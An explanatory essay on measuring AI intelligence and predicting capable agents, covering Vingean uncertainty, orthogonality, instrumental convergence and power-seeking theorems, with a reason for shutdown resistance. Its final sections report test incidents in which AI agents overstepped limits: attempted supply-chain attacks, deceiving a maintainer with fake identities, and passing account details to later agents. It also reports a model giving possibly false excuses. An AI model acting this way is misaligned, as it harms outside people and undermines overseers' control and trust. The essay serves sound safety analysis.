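Suppose there is a good outcome and a bad one, each with a baseline probability of one half. Raising the chance of the good outcome to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99 per cent scores 2.3. If a coin toss decides between taking the first action and doing nothing, the chance of the good outcome is 70 per cent. This scores 0.13, well below 0.37, the average of the scores for the two options, so the sixth property fails. Garrabrant's measure has the other five exact properties. But it gives an infinite score to any action that guarantees the good outcome, even flipping a light switch,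 and it needs a baseline just as Yudkowsky's does.

Some people disagree that the score should follow expected utility. For someone who cares only about money, a dull job may pay better than a successful robbery, but the robbery is probably harder. The fifth property requires the job to score higher. The researchers replied that we may want to give credit only for useful achievements. Both views seem reasonable, which suggests that "optimisation" refers to at least two quantities, the difficulty of what an agent does and how much the agent gains from it.

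### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formal measure of it avoids some of these problems. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an agent acts repeatedly, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward if it's right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If each coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, an agent that notices and switches to guessing two will be right in 81 per cent of rounds, while one that keeps guessing one will be right in 18 per cent.

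The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in all environments that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

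Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the others. Agent B earns 0.5 in the simplest and the maximum of 1 in each of the others. A scores 0.113 and B scores 0.095, so A counts as more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection is reasonable, because someone who hires an agent to run a hospital has no particular reason to care most about environments that short programs can describe.

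Unlike optimisation power, the universal intelligence measure doesn't require an observer to guess what the agent wants, because the environment supplies the goal through its rewards. The score therefore describes how well an agent pursues goals that others set, and a very able agent that didn't care about the rewards would score badly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the exact value is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test. This is because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment.

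The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Computer scientists call the choice of language the choice of a universal Turing machine, or reference machine. When predicting sequences, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the intelligence measure has no such protection. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible universal intelligence when it is scored using its own reference machine. They built a reference machine on which a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it never receives any reward again.

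An AIXI that uses this machine initially believes it's probably in the peculiar environment, so it keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. That environment looks normal to an agent that obeys, so the agent never sees evidence that its belief is wrong. It could find out only by disobeying, which seems too risky. In sequence prediction, by contrast, a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, which the predictor can see and learn from.

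The scores can change just as drastically. As a simplified example, suppose an environment with 99.9 per cent of the total weight gives an agent full reward as long as it has only moved left, and no reward once it has moved right. An agent that always moves left scores at least 0.999. An agent that tries both directions in its first two moves can score little more than 0.001, if rewards before it moves right count for almost nothing. Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitable reference machine, any computable policy gets arbitrarily close to the highest score. AIXI can get arbitrarily close to the lowest if it was built for a different reference machine.

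Leike and Hutter's result means that the formula alone doesn't establish which of two agents is more intelligent, although nobody would choose such a strange machine for a real test, and an ordinary programming language might give sensible rankings. Researchers have tried to identify a "natural" machine, for example by requiring short translations between it and an accepted reference machine. Leike notes in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Choosing a baseline for optimisation power raises much the same difficulty, because someone must also decide what counts as likely before any agent acts.

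### Equal power and opposite preferences

Even with an agreed baseline, the number of bits doesn't determine what happens. Suppose two AI systems each control the sluice gates of a dam above a town, and a million possible schedules for opening the gates are equally likely in the baseline. One system ranks the schedules by how dry they keep the town, and the other ranks them in reverse order. Each finds and carries out its top-ranked schedule, so both exert 19.9 bits of optimisation, even though the first keeps its town dry and the second floods its town.

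Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization* that powerful optimisers need not share the same preferences, and that some would steer the future towards bad outcomes. He thought a high score mattered because a system with very little power can't do much good or much harm.

A mistake about the goals also distorts the measurement of power. The second system chose the schedule that floods the town most severely. An engineer who assumed it was trying to keep the town dry would find every possible schedule at least as good as the one it chose. The engineer would therefore give it a score of 0 bits and might conclude that it could not control the water.

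## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than the predictor?

If the engineer at the dam had known that the second system's goal was a flood, they could have predicted one without knowing which of the million schedules it would choose. Predicting the schedule is much harder. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had the same difficulty when he tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, recounts that the editor John Campbell told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

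### Deep Blue's moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. A spectator who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. Nobody in the audience was that good, so nobody there could have predicted every move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this: in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers also had to give up knowing its exact moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

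A reader objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact move. That's true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle that a predictor can't foresee a smarter agent's exact moves therefore applies to people who have limited time and no machine to help them.

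In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This rules out predicting every decision, but many individual decisions are easy to predict. For example, a beginner can guess where a grandmaster will move a threatened queen when only one square is safe. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance.

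The programmers also knew how Deep Blue chose its moves. It searched through possible continuations for positions it rated as good for itself, so they could be sure it would try to win. They could predict that it would succeed against an opponent it clearly outclassed. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for when we become less sure of an agent's moves and surer of the result as the agent gets better.

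### What a surprising move shows

A spectator can still give well-calibrated odds on each move. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, that draws its moves at random from the spectator's odds for Deep Blue. At every turn, the spectator has the same expectations about either player's next move, but different expectations about who will win. Suppose the spectator's odds at each turn give a combined 5 per cent chance to moves that would lose the game. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has an 87 per cent chance of playing at least one of them. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of them because it can usually recognise them.

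If RandomBlue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder. If Deep Blue makes the same move, the spectator probably missed something, because Deep Blue compared it with the move the spectator expected and rated it higher.

Being hard to predict does not by itself show that an agent is capable. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also surprising, and will predictably lose. *more on predicting agents* suggests comparing two agents' intelligence by which one can predict the other. In its example, an agent's choices follow a mathematical curve, and a predictor that can only represent simpler curves will often be wrong. One reader objected that, by this measure, a random number generator would count as more intelligent than anybody.

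Even a strong program's surprising moves can be mistakes. Deep Blue's last move in the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov allegedly came from a bug that triggered a fail-safe when the program couldn't choose a move. If so, anyone who took the move for deep strategy overestimated the program.

### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* has an example without an opponent. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. At each junction, the visitor can't tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but is confident that it will reach the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a completely different route.

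With most predictions, the reasoning that gives the outcome also gives the steps along the way. If a coin shows heads and someone turns it over every minute, we can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes without going through each turn, and by the same rule it will show tails after 37. The visitor's reasoning predicts the destination but not which turn will be taken at any junction.

One reader saw nothing mysterious in predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, because a thermostat works the same way. If it's set to 20 °C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Another reader noted that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that makes gravity intelligent. Unlike the ball, an intelligent agent can find another way to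 its goal when something blocks it. A driver takes another road if the police close one, whereas the ball comes to rest on the cover if someone covers the hole.

The visitor's prediction depends on four conditions:

1. The visitor knows the driver's goal.
2. The driver pursues it consistently.
3. The goal is achievable in the time available.
4. The driver is known to be good enough at this task. In a contest, this means an established advantage over the opponent.

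### When a condition is missing

Someone who doesn't know where a car is going can guess from past trips. If the last five all ended at a hospital, the sixth probably will too. Even without that history, they can expect the driver to keep to the road and refuel when the tank is low, because almost any journey requires it. In a similar example from Arbital, an engineer who finds superconducting cables inside a giant alien machine can guess that they carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. The same reasoning underlies instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals would pursue the same means. Bostrom, quoted by Yampolskiy, made a bolder prediction of this kind, that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That seems plausible for goals that benefit from more matter and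 energy, but an agent that wanted only to finish one proof might not expand at all.

A driver who doesn't pursue the goal consistently is predictable only for a while. Suppose the driver has a 5 per cent chance of switching destinations in every ten minutes. A half-hour trip will still go as planned 86 per cent of the time, but an eight-hour trip only 9 per cent of the time. The visitor can still rule out some locations, since an ordinary car won't be 300 kilometres away after an hour. How consistently AI systems pursue their goals is a separate empirical question.

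If the airport is 60 kilometres away and the flight leaves in ten minutes, the visitor will miss it. This prediction is safer than the original because it doesn't depend on the driver's ability. If the visitor doesn't know how bad the traffic is, they can only expect the driver to do about as well as the traffic allows.

The fourth condition was not met when Deep Blue first played a match against Kasparov, in February 1996. Its programmers knew its goal, it pursued that goal consistently, and Kasparov was beatable, so the other three were met. Deep Blue won the first game but lost the match four points to two. It won the 1997 rematch by only one point. The programmers could have predicted with great confidence that it would beat a club player, but not that it would beat the world champion.

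Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. He is too weak at chess to judge from their moves which of them is better, and says he would guess the same move for either player in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only how likely he thinks Kasparov is to win. He has to base that belief on past results, which an Elo rating summarises.

### Closed and open domains

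Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, even though the novice can list the legal moves. The novice can still contain it easily in the wider world, because they know it won't reach out and upset the board.

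In a very small closed domain, even a much smarter agent cannot surprise the predictor. Two people who know the basic strategies of noughts and crosses will always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. This assumes that the agent cannot act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a player that does so by using its circuits as a radio transmitter, getting on to the internet and offering a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent.

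He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win in ways we wouldn't recognise as solutions even if we saw them beforehand. Someone in the 11th century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they didn't know the physics. An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter than us. A program that searches designs no engineer would consider may produce strange results even if it is worse than an engineer overall.

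Some predictions are easier in open domains because more routes lead to the goal, so blocking a few of them is less likely to stop a capable agent. It is harder to predict outcomes the agent doesn't care about. This hardly matters in chess, where few people care about the final position beyond whether the game was won, lost or drawn. When an AI is told to cut a firm's costs, however, its operators also care about the audit logs. They can predict with some confidence that costs will fall, but what happens to the logs depends on which of countless methods the AI uses. Yampolskiy thinks the great majority of paths to any desirable state are unsafe or otherwise undesirable.

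The operators might block every method they can think of for deleting the logs. In chess, they could check a complete list of moves to see whether they had succeeded, but in a computer network they can be no more confident of success than they are that their list of methods is complete.

People disagree about how incomplete such lists are. Yampolskiy cites Arbital's argument that people in the 10th century couldn't have foreseen what people in the 20th could do, so we have little reason to think we're the first generation to know all the relevant laws. But chemists understand their field well enough to be sure that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that a superintelligence's inventions may look familiar, because the laws of physics that shape ours would shape them too. These are good reasons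 to rule out particular methods, but they seldom rule out the goal, since an agent that wants to be rich doesn't need to make gold.

### Chaos

Some limits apply to every agent. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works out one of them for a simplified machine with three round bumpers. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, $L$, are 5 centimetres. If the ball hits a bumper slightly off the expected point, it leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and the error widens on the way to the next bumper. After $N$ bounces, an initial error of $\delta_0$ has grown to at least

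$$\delta_N = \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N \delta_0 = 5^N \delta_0$$

If the launch is off by the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, the error grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and the ball might miss the next bumper. An error of a tenth of a millimetre grows that large in three or four bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise therefore lets us predict only eight or nine more bounces, and quantum physics prevents anyone from predicting much further.

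Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as another example. More than about ten days ahead, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than guessing from a place's historical climate. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

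But an agent can often avoid the chaos. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them, so it rarely goes near the bumpers. A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that agents can sometimes remove the chaos, as when a rapid vibration holds a double pendulum upright. It also says that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, since chaos limits human planning too and people still achieve a great deal.

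Both sides seem right about different predictions. A forecaster can safely say that no AI will predict the exact day of a storm three months ahead. But an AI might still protect a harvest from storms, because it could build stronger greenhouses without knowing the date.

### Hard problems

Computational hardness also limits every agent. A program that finds the shortest route through a set of towns may need far more time for each town added. If every extra town doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more towns in the same time.

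Naam has used the hardness of problems to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. The essayist Gwern Branwen breaks this kind of argument into steps in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The argument is that most important problems are hard, so agents can solve only small cases of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the others, so it gains only a small extra reward, which has only small long-term effects.

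Gwern replies that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which agents often don't need. Researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

But this reply also implies a limit. If a haulier's routes are already within 1 per cent of the shortest, no AI can shorten them by more than 1 per cent. The imagined AI could cut a fuel bill by a fifth only because the old schedule was so wasteful. Gwern answers that a small improvement can be worth a lot in a competitive business. If a haulier has revenue of 100 million dollars, a profit of 3 million and driving costs of 50 million, cutting those driving costs by 1 per cent raises its profit by a sixth.

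Small advantages can also compound. Gwern calculates from Elo ratings that the 2016 chess program Komodo would score 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we treat that as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This ignores draws, but if some of the remaining 6 per cent came from draws, Komodo would lose even fewer matches. More seriously, the calculation assumes that the games are independent. If Carlsen found a type of position that the program always misplayed, he could steer every game towards it. Kasparov did something similar in the last game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, when he played slowly for long-term advantages that the program didn't detect.

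Encryption better supports the view that computational hardness limits a smarter agent. Its designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases, and a key that is almost right is useless. If the only method is to try every key, a computer a million times faster can search keys only about 20 bits longer in the same time. But Gwern points out that America's National Security Agency often gets around encryption by stealing keys, exploiting software bugs or intercepting computers in the post. An agent in an open domain may likewise reach its goal without solving the hard problem.

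Gwern's reply refutes the claim that computational hardness must keep AI's practical advantage small. It doesn't establish how large the advantage will be, which varies between tasks such as planning delivery routes, playing chess and breaking codes. Gwern calls for a much more detailed analysis, from computing resources to performance on actual tasks, before anyone sets a limit.

### What a general score adds

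These predictions depend on facts about a particular agent and task: what the agent wants, how consistently it pursues that, what the situation allows, and how well it has done at similar tasks. If the agent has attempted few similar tasks, a general score can help predict how well it will do.

The imagined AI achieved ten of its twelve goals. Suppose that systems with a high test score achieve 80 per cent of such goals on average, and systems with a lower score achieve 60 per cent. Suppose also that the score deserves as much weight as four observed attempts. A standard way to combine it with the record is

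$$P = \frac{4m + s}{4 + n}$$

where $m$ is the average success rate for systems with that score, $s$ is the number of successes and $n$ is the number of attempts. Without a record, the forecaster would give the high scorer an 80 per cent chance of achieving the next goal and the low scorer 60 per cent. After ten successes in twelve attempts, the estimates are about 83 and 78 per cent. After 100 successes in 120, they are less than one point apart.

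A system's record on chip layouts and delivery schedules is less useful for predicting how it will handle a labour dispute, so a general capability score becomes more useful for that task. But the score can't correct a mistake about the system's goal. If a haulier's system is minimising the fuel that drivers write down, rather than the fuel they use, a forecaster who expects it to save fuel may be more wrong the more capable the system is.

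## Does greater ability tell us what an AI will try to do?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that we can't infer an agent's goals from its ability, but may be able to infer some of the means it will use. Forecasters who don't know an AI's goals might still try to infer them from its ability, because people often expect very intelligent beings to want sensible things.

### Intelligence and final goals

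Bostrom's orthogonality thesis describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Under the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. For example, a program that searches for the shortest delivery route will search just as thoroughly for the longest if a programmer reverses the sign of its score. Likewise, the two systems at the dams had equal power and opposite preferences.

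Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory, as with AIXI, and physically.

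Showing that something is possible doesn't show how common it is. A woman can be taller than almost any man, but men are taller on average. Among the AI systems that companies actually build, the more capable ones could behave better on average, for example if companies spent the most on safety training for their most capable models. They could also behave worse, or ability could be almost unrelated to conduct, as IQ is to theft at work.

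### Would an intelligent agent correct its goals?

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that counting sand is pointless, or that harming people to do it is wrong, and would choose a better goal. Bostrom replies that an agent could believe its goal is worthless and pursue it anyway if, as the philosopher David Hume thought, beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argues, a strong enough desire might outweigh the belief, or an agent might be an excellent planner without ever forming the belief.

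Bostrom also uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very skilled at comparing dentists, negotiating a discount and booking the most painful treatment for a Tuesday.

These replies depend partly on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence includes understanding what is worth wanting can reject the thesis. But skill at planning makes an agent effective, so a forecaster has to worry about any agent that has it, whatever else it lacks. Language models learn about planning and morality from the same human writing, so in practice they may acquire both together. Even then, a model could know what people consider wrong without caring about it, just as a successful fraudster usually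 understands what the victims would object to.

Bostrom adds that an agent normally has a reason to keep its final goals, because it judges any change by the goals it has now. Someone devoted to saving a forest would refuse a pill that made them care only about stamps, since the forest would then lose a defender. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or one that might already want to become more compassionate. Similarly, people who decide to have a child often expect to love the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now.

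In these exceptions, the agent's existing goals give it reasons to change its goals, so a forecaster who knows only that the agent is intelligent can't predict the change. The argument also assumes that the agent has definite final goals. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are, and the same might be true of a trained AI.

### Common means to different ends

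In two 2008 papers, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five means that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

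Bostrom prefers not to call these goals drives, because the word suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns because failing to would cause trouble for almost any plan they have, not because they feel an urge to. An AI could likewise avoid being switched off without fearing death, because it can't finish its task when it's off.

Even a very limited goal could lead an agent to gather resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it's 99 per cent sure it has made them correctly, and each inspection removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt. One inspection makes it 99.9 per cent sure and another 99.99 per cent, but no number makes it certain. If inspections use up nothing it cares about, it always has a reason to do another and to acquire the equipment for it. An agent that also cared even slightly about saving electricity would stop after a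 few.

Whether an agent pursues any item on the list depends partly on whether the benefit justifies the effort. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence of its own, and that one without easy ways to gather resources may not find the effort worthwhile. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

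The philosopher David Thorstad points out that showing power would help an agent doesn't establish that the agent will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Owning a car would help nearly everyone in a city get to more places, but many people don't buy one, and hardly anyone steals one.

Bostrom thinks predictions from instrumental convergence become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because more intelligent agents are more likely to notice what would help them. He doesn't claim that this makes their behaviour easy to predict. A forecaster might correctly predict that an AI will seek more computing time without knowing whether it will save up for it, ask for it or steal it.

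### Three choices in four

A small example shows how such a tendency can arise without any desire for power. An agent has two possible actions. The first leads to a single end state, A. The second lets it go on to whichever it prefers of B, C and D. Suppose that the value it places on each end state is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it takes the second action is

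$$P = \frac{3}{1 + 3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

If one action leads only to end state A and a second keeps three other end states open, there are 24 ways to rank the four. A comes first in 6 of them, so an agent that always does what is best by its own ranking, with no randomness, takes the second action under the other 18, or three quarters of the possible rankings. If A is being switched off and the second action keeps 99 other end states open, only one in 100 of the possible rankings favours being switched off.

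*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves theorems that extend this counting to agents that act over many steps. A reward function gives each state of the environment a number, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. The theorems apply to environments with a particular symmetry, in which the options that one action leaves open include a copy of those that another leaves open. Shuffling any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. For at least half of them, the action that leaves more options open is at least as good as the other.

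"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of two end states is worth 2/3 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4, so a state from which the agent can reach three end states has more power than one from which it can reach two.

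Power-seeking is not optimal by definition. An appendix to the paper shows that an action can lead to more power without being more likely to be optimal. Suppose a traveller can go north to a junction with roads to A, B and C, or east to a junction with roads to D and E. Shorter roads also lead straight from the start to A and B. The northern junction gives the traveller more power. But if each destination is equally likely to be the favourite, a traveller who prefers to arrive sooner will go north one time in five, when the favourite is C, and east two times in five, when it is D or E.

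### From theorems to trained systems

These counts depend on how the modeller divides the world into end states. If the modeller splits being switched off into three end states, with the memory kept, archived or erased, the toy example has six end states and the agent chooses each action half the time. Splitting one fire into eight kinds also changed an optimisation score. The theorems give an answer once the modeller has described the environment, but a forecaster can't use them to work out which description matches the distinctions that matter to a real system's goals.

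Counting reward functions also doesn't show how likely training is to produce one of them, because developers don't choose goals at random. If they want a system that accepts being switched off, they can aim for the 6 rankings out of 24 that put A first, and a skilled developer can succeed even though those rankings are a minority. And the theorems describe optimal policies, whereas a trained model may act from habit or imitate its training data, and may fail to notice that an action would give it more options.

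The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis. He gave agents random desires and asked which choices they would tend to make if they were rational. He found that they tended to leave less to chance, keep their existing desires and choose actions that allow more choices later. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, which include gathering resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. The toy example illustrates his point, because the agent that keeps B, C and D open has more options without reducing anyone else's.

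If training leaves an AI's attitude to being switched off to chance, its developers shouldn't assume that it will be indifferent, because most goals it might have are easier to achieve while it's running. How strongly this applies depends on how far ahead the system plans and what else it learned in training.

### Do abler systems pursue goals more consistently?

All these arguments are about agents that pursue the same goal from one day to the next. If AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable, the arguments will fit them better.

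Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are consistent. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a utility that would predict the choices. No set of utilities can represent circular preferences, such as preferring a holiday to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a holiday. A model that chose at random would, on average, produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have coherent value systems and that coherence increases with scale.

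A model's choices between short descriptions are only indirect evidence of what it will do during hours of work. Meyer and colleagues found that the labels on the options drive many questionnaire answers, so it is also worth checking whether such preferences hold when the options are reordered or reworded.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in models' mistakes. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

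$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times, and 1 for a model whose errors cancel out on average.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. On every task, errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, which could explain the pattern, so they compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were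 considerably less consistent.

The effect of size was less clear. On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though the data were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point on a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, variance made up a larger share of their error. The researchers predict that AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

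That prediction relies on a measure that can be misleading for rare failures. Suppose a model passes a single test with probability $p$, and score each run 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its average score is $p$, so its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the total is $1-p$. Its error-incoherence is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single test, a model that passes 40 per cent of the time scores 0.4 for incoherence, and one that passes 90 per cent scores 0.9. The better model looks more incoherent just because it fails less often. This needn't happen across many tests, since a model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth scores 0. Comparing longer answers with shorter ones is more convincing than comparing models of different sizes, because accuracy hardly differed between the longer and shorter halves.

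The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choosing between a holiday and a bicycle is a short, easy task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions. Both results could be true of the same model, just as a chess player can want to win every game and still lose each one in a different way. The studies disagree about long, difficult tasks. Mazeika and colleagues' short choices hardly test these, and Hägele and colleagues' evidence on them comes from models that are now well behind the best.

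### Unsanctioned actions in real tests

An accident in July 2026 provided some direct evidence of how conduct varies between current models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

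Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the two models, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). If the two models were equally inclined to take such action and all the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned action only about 2 per cent of the time.

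But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. The comparison would be unfair to Mythos 5 if it had more of those runs than GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so mistakes in the prompt can't explain every case.

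AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block attacks. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. So the figures don't show how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use.

AISI thinks the agents acted this way to complete their assigned task. That fits instrumental convergence in one respect, since fake accounts and a stranger's trust were means to an unrelated end. But it isn't evidence that the models had strange final goals, because the testers had given them that end.

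### Attacks in simulation

AISI then built a test of this behaviour that could not hurt anyone. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* and ran each five times. Most gave the model a hacking task and a summary of earlier attempts, which had all failed. Other language models simulated the internet and everyone on it, and the cyber classifiers were off. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to plant malicious code in software outside the permitted targets.

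Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. The rate rose with each newer and more capable model, but three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and all three come from the same company.

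The rate also depends on what a model is able to do. To get as far as planting code, a model had to create an account, which meant getting past checks designed to keep out automated programs. Many runs ended there. If $t$ is the chance that a model starts an attack and $s$ is the chance that it gets to the last stage once it has started, the recorded rate is

$$r = t \times s$$

Suppose GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally inclined to attack, and each starts an attack in half its runs. If Astra reaches the last stage in 58 per cent of its attacks and Sol in 13 per cent, they will reach it in about 29 and 6 per cent of all runs. Souly and colleagues report that Astra also took unsanctioned actions more often in general, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of it.

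GPT-6 Astra also often noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. If it attacked because it thought nobody was real, the test overstates the danger outside a simulation. Souly and colleagues still found its conduct worrying, partly because it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real. It also cited nonexistent faults, such as a missing character in a complete code, so its talk of simulation may have been an excuse.

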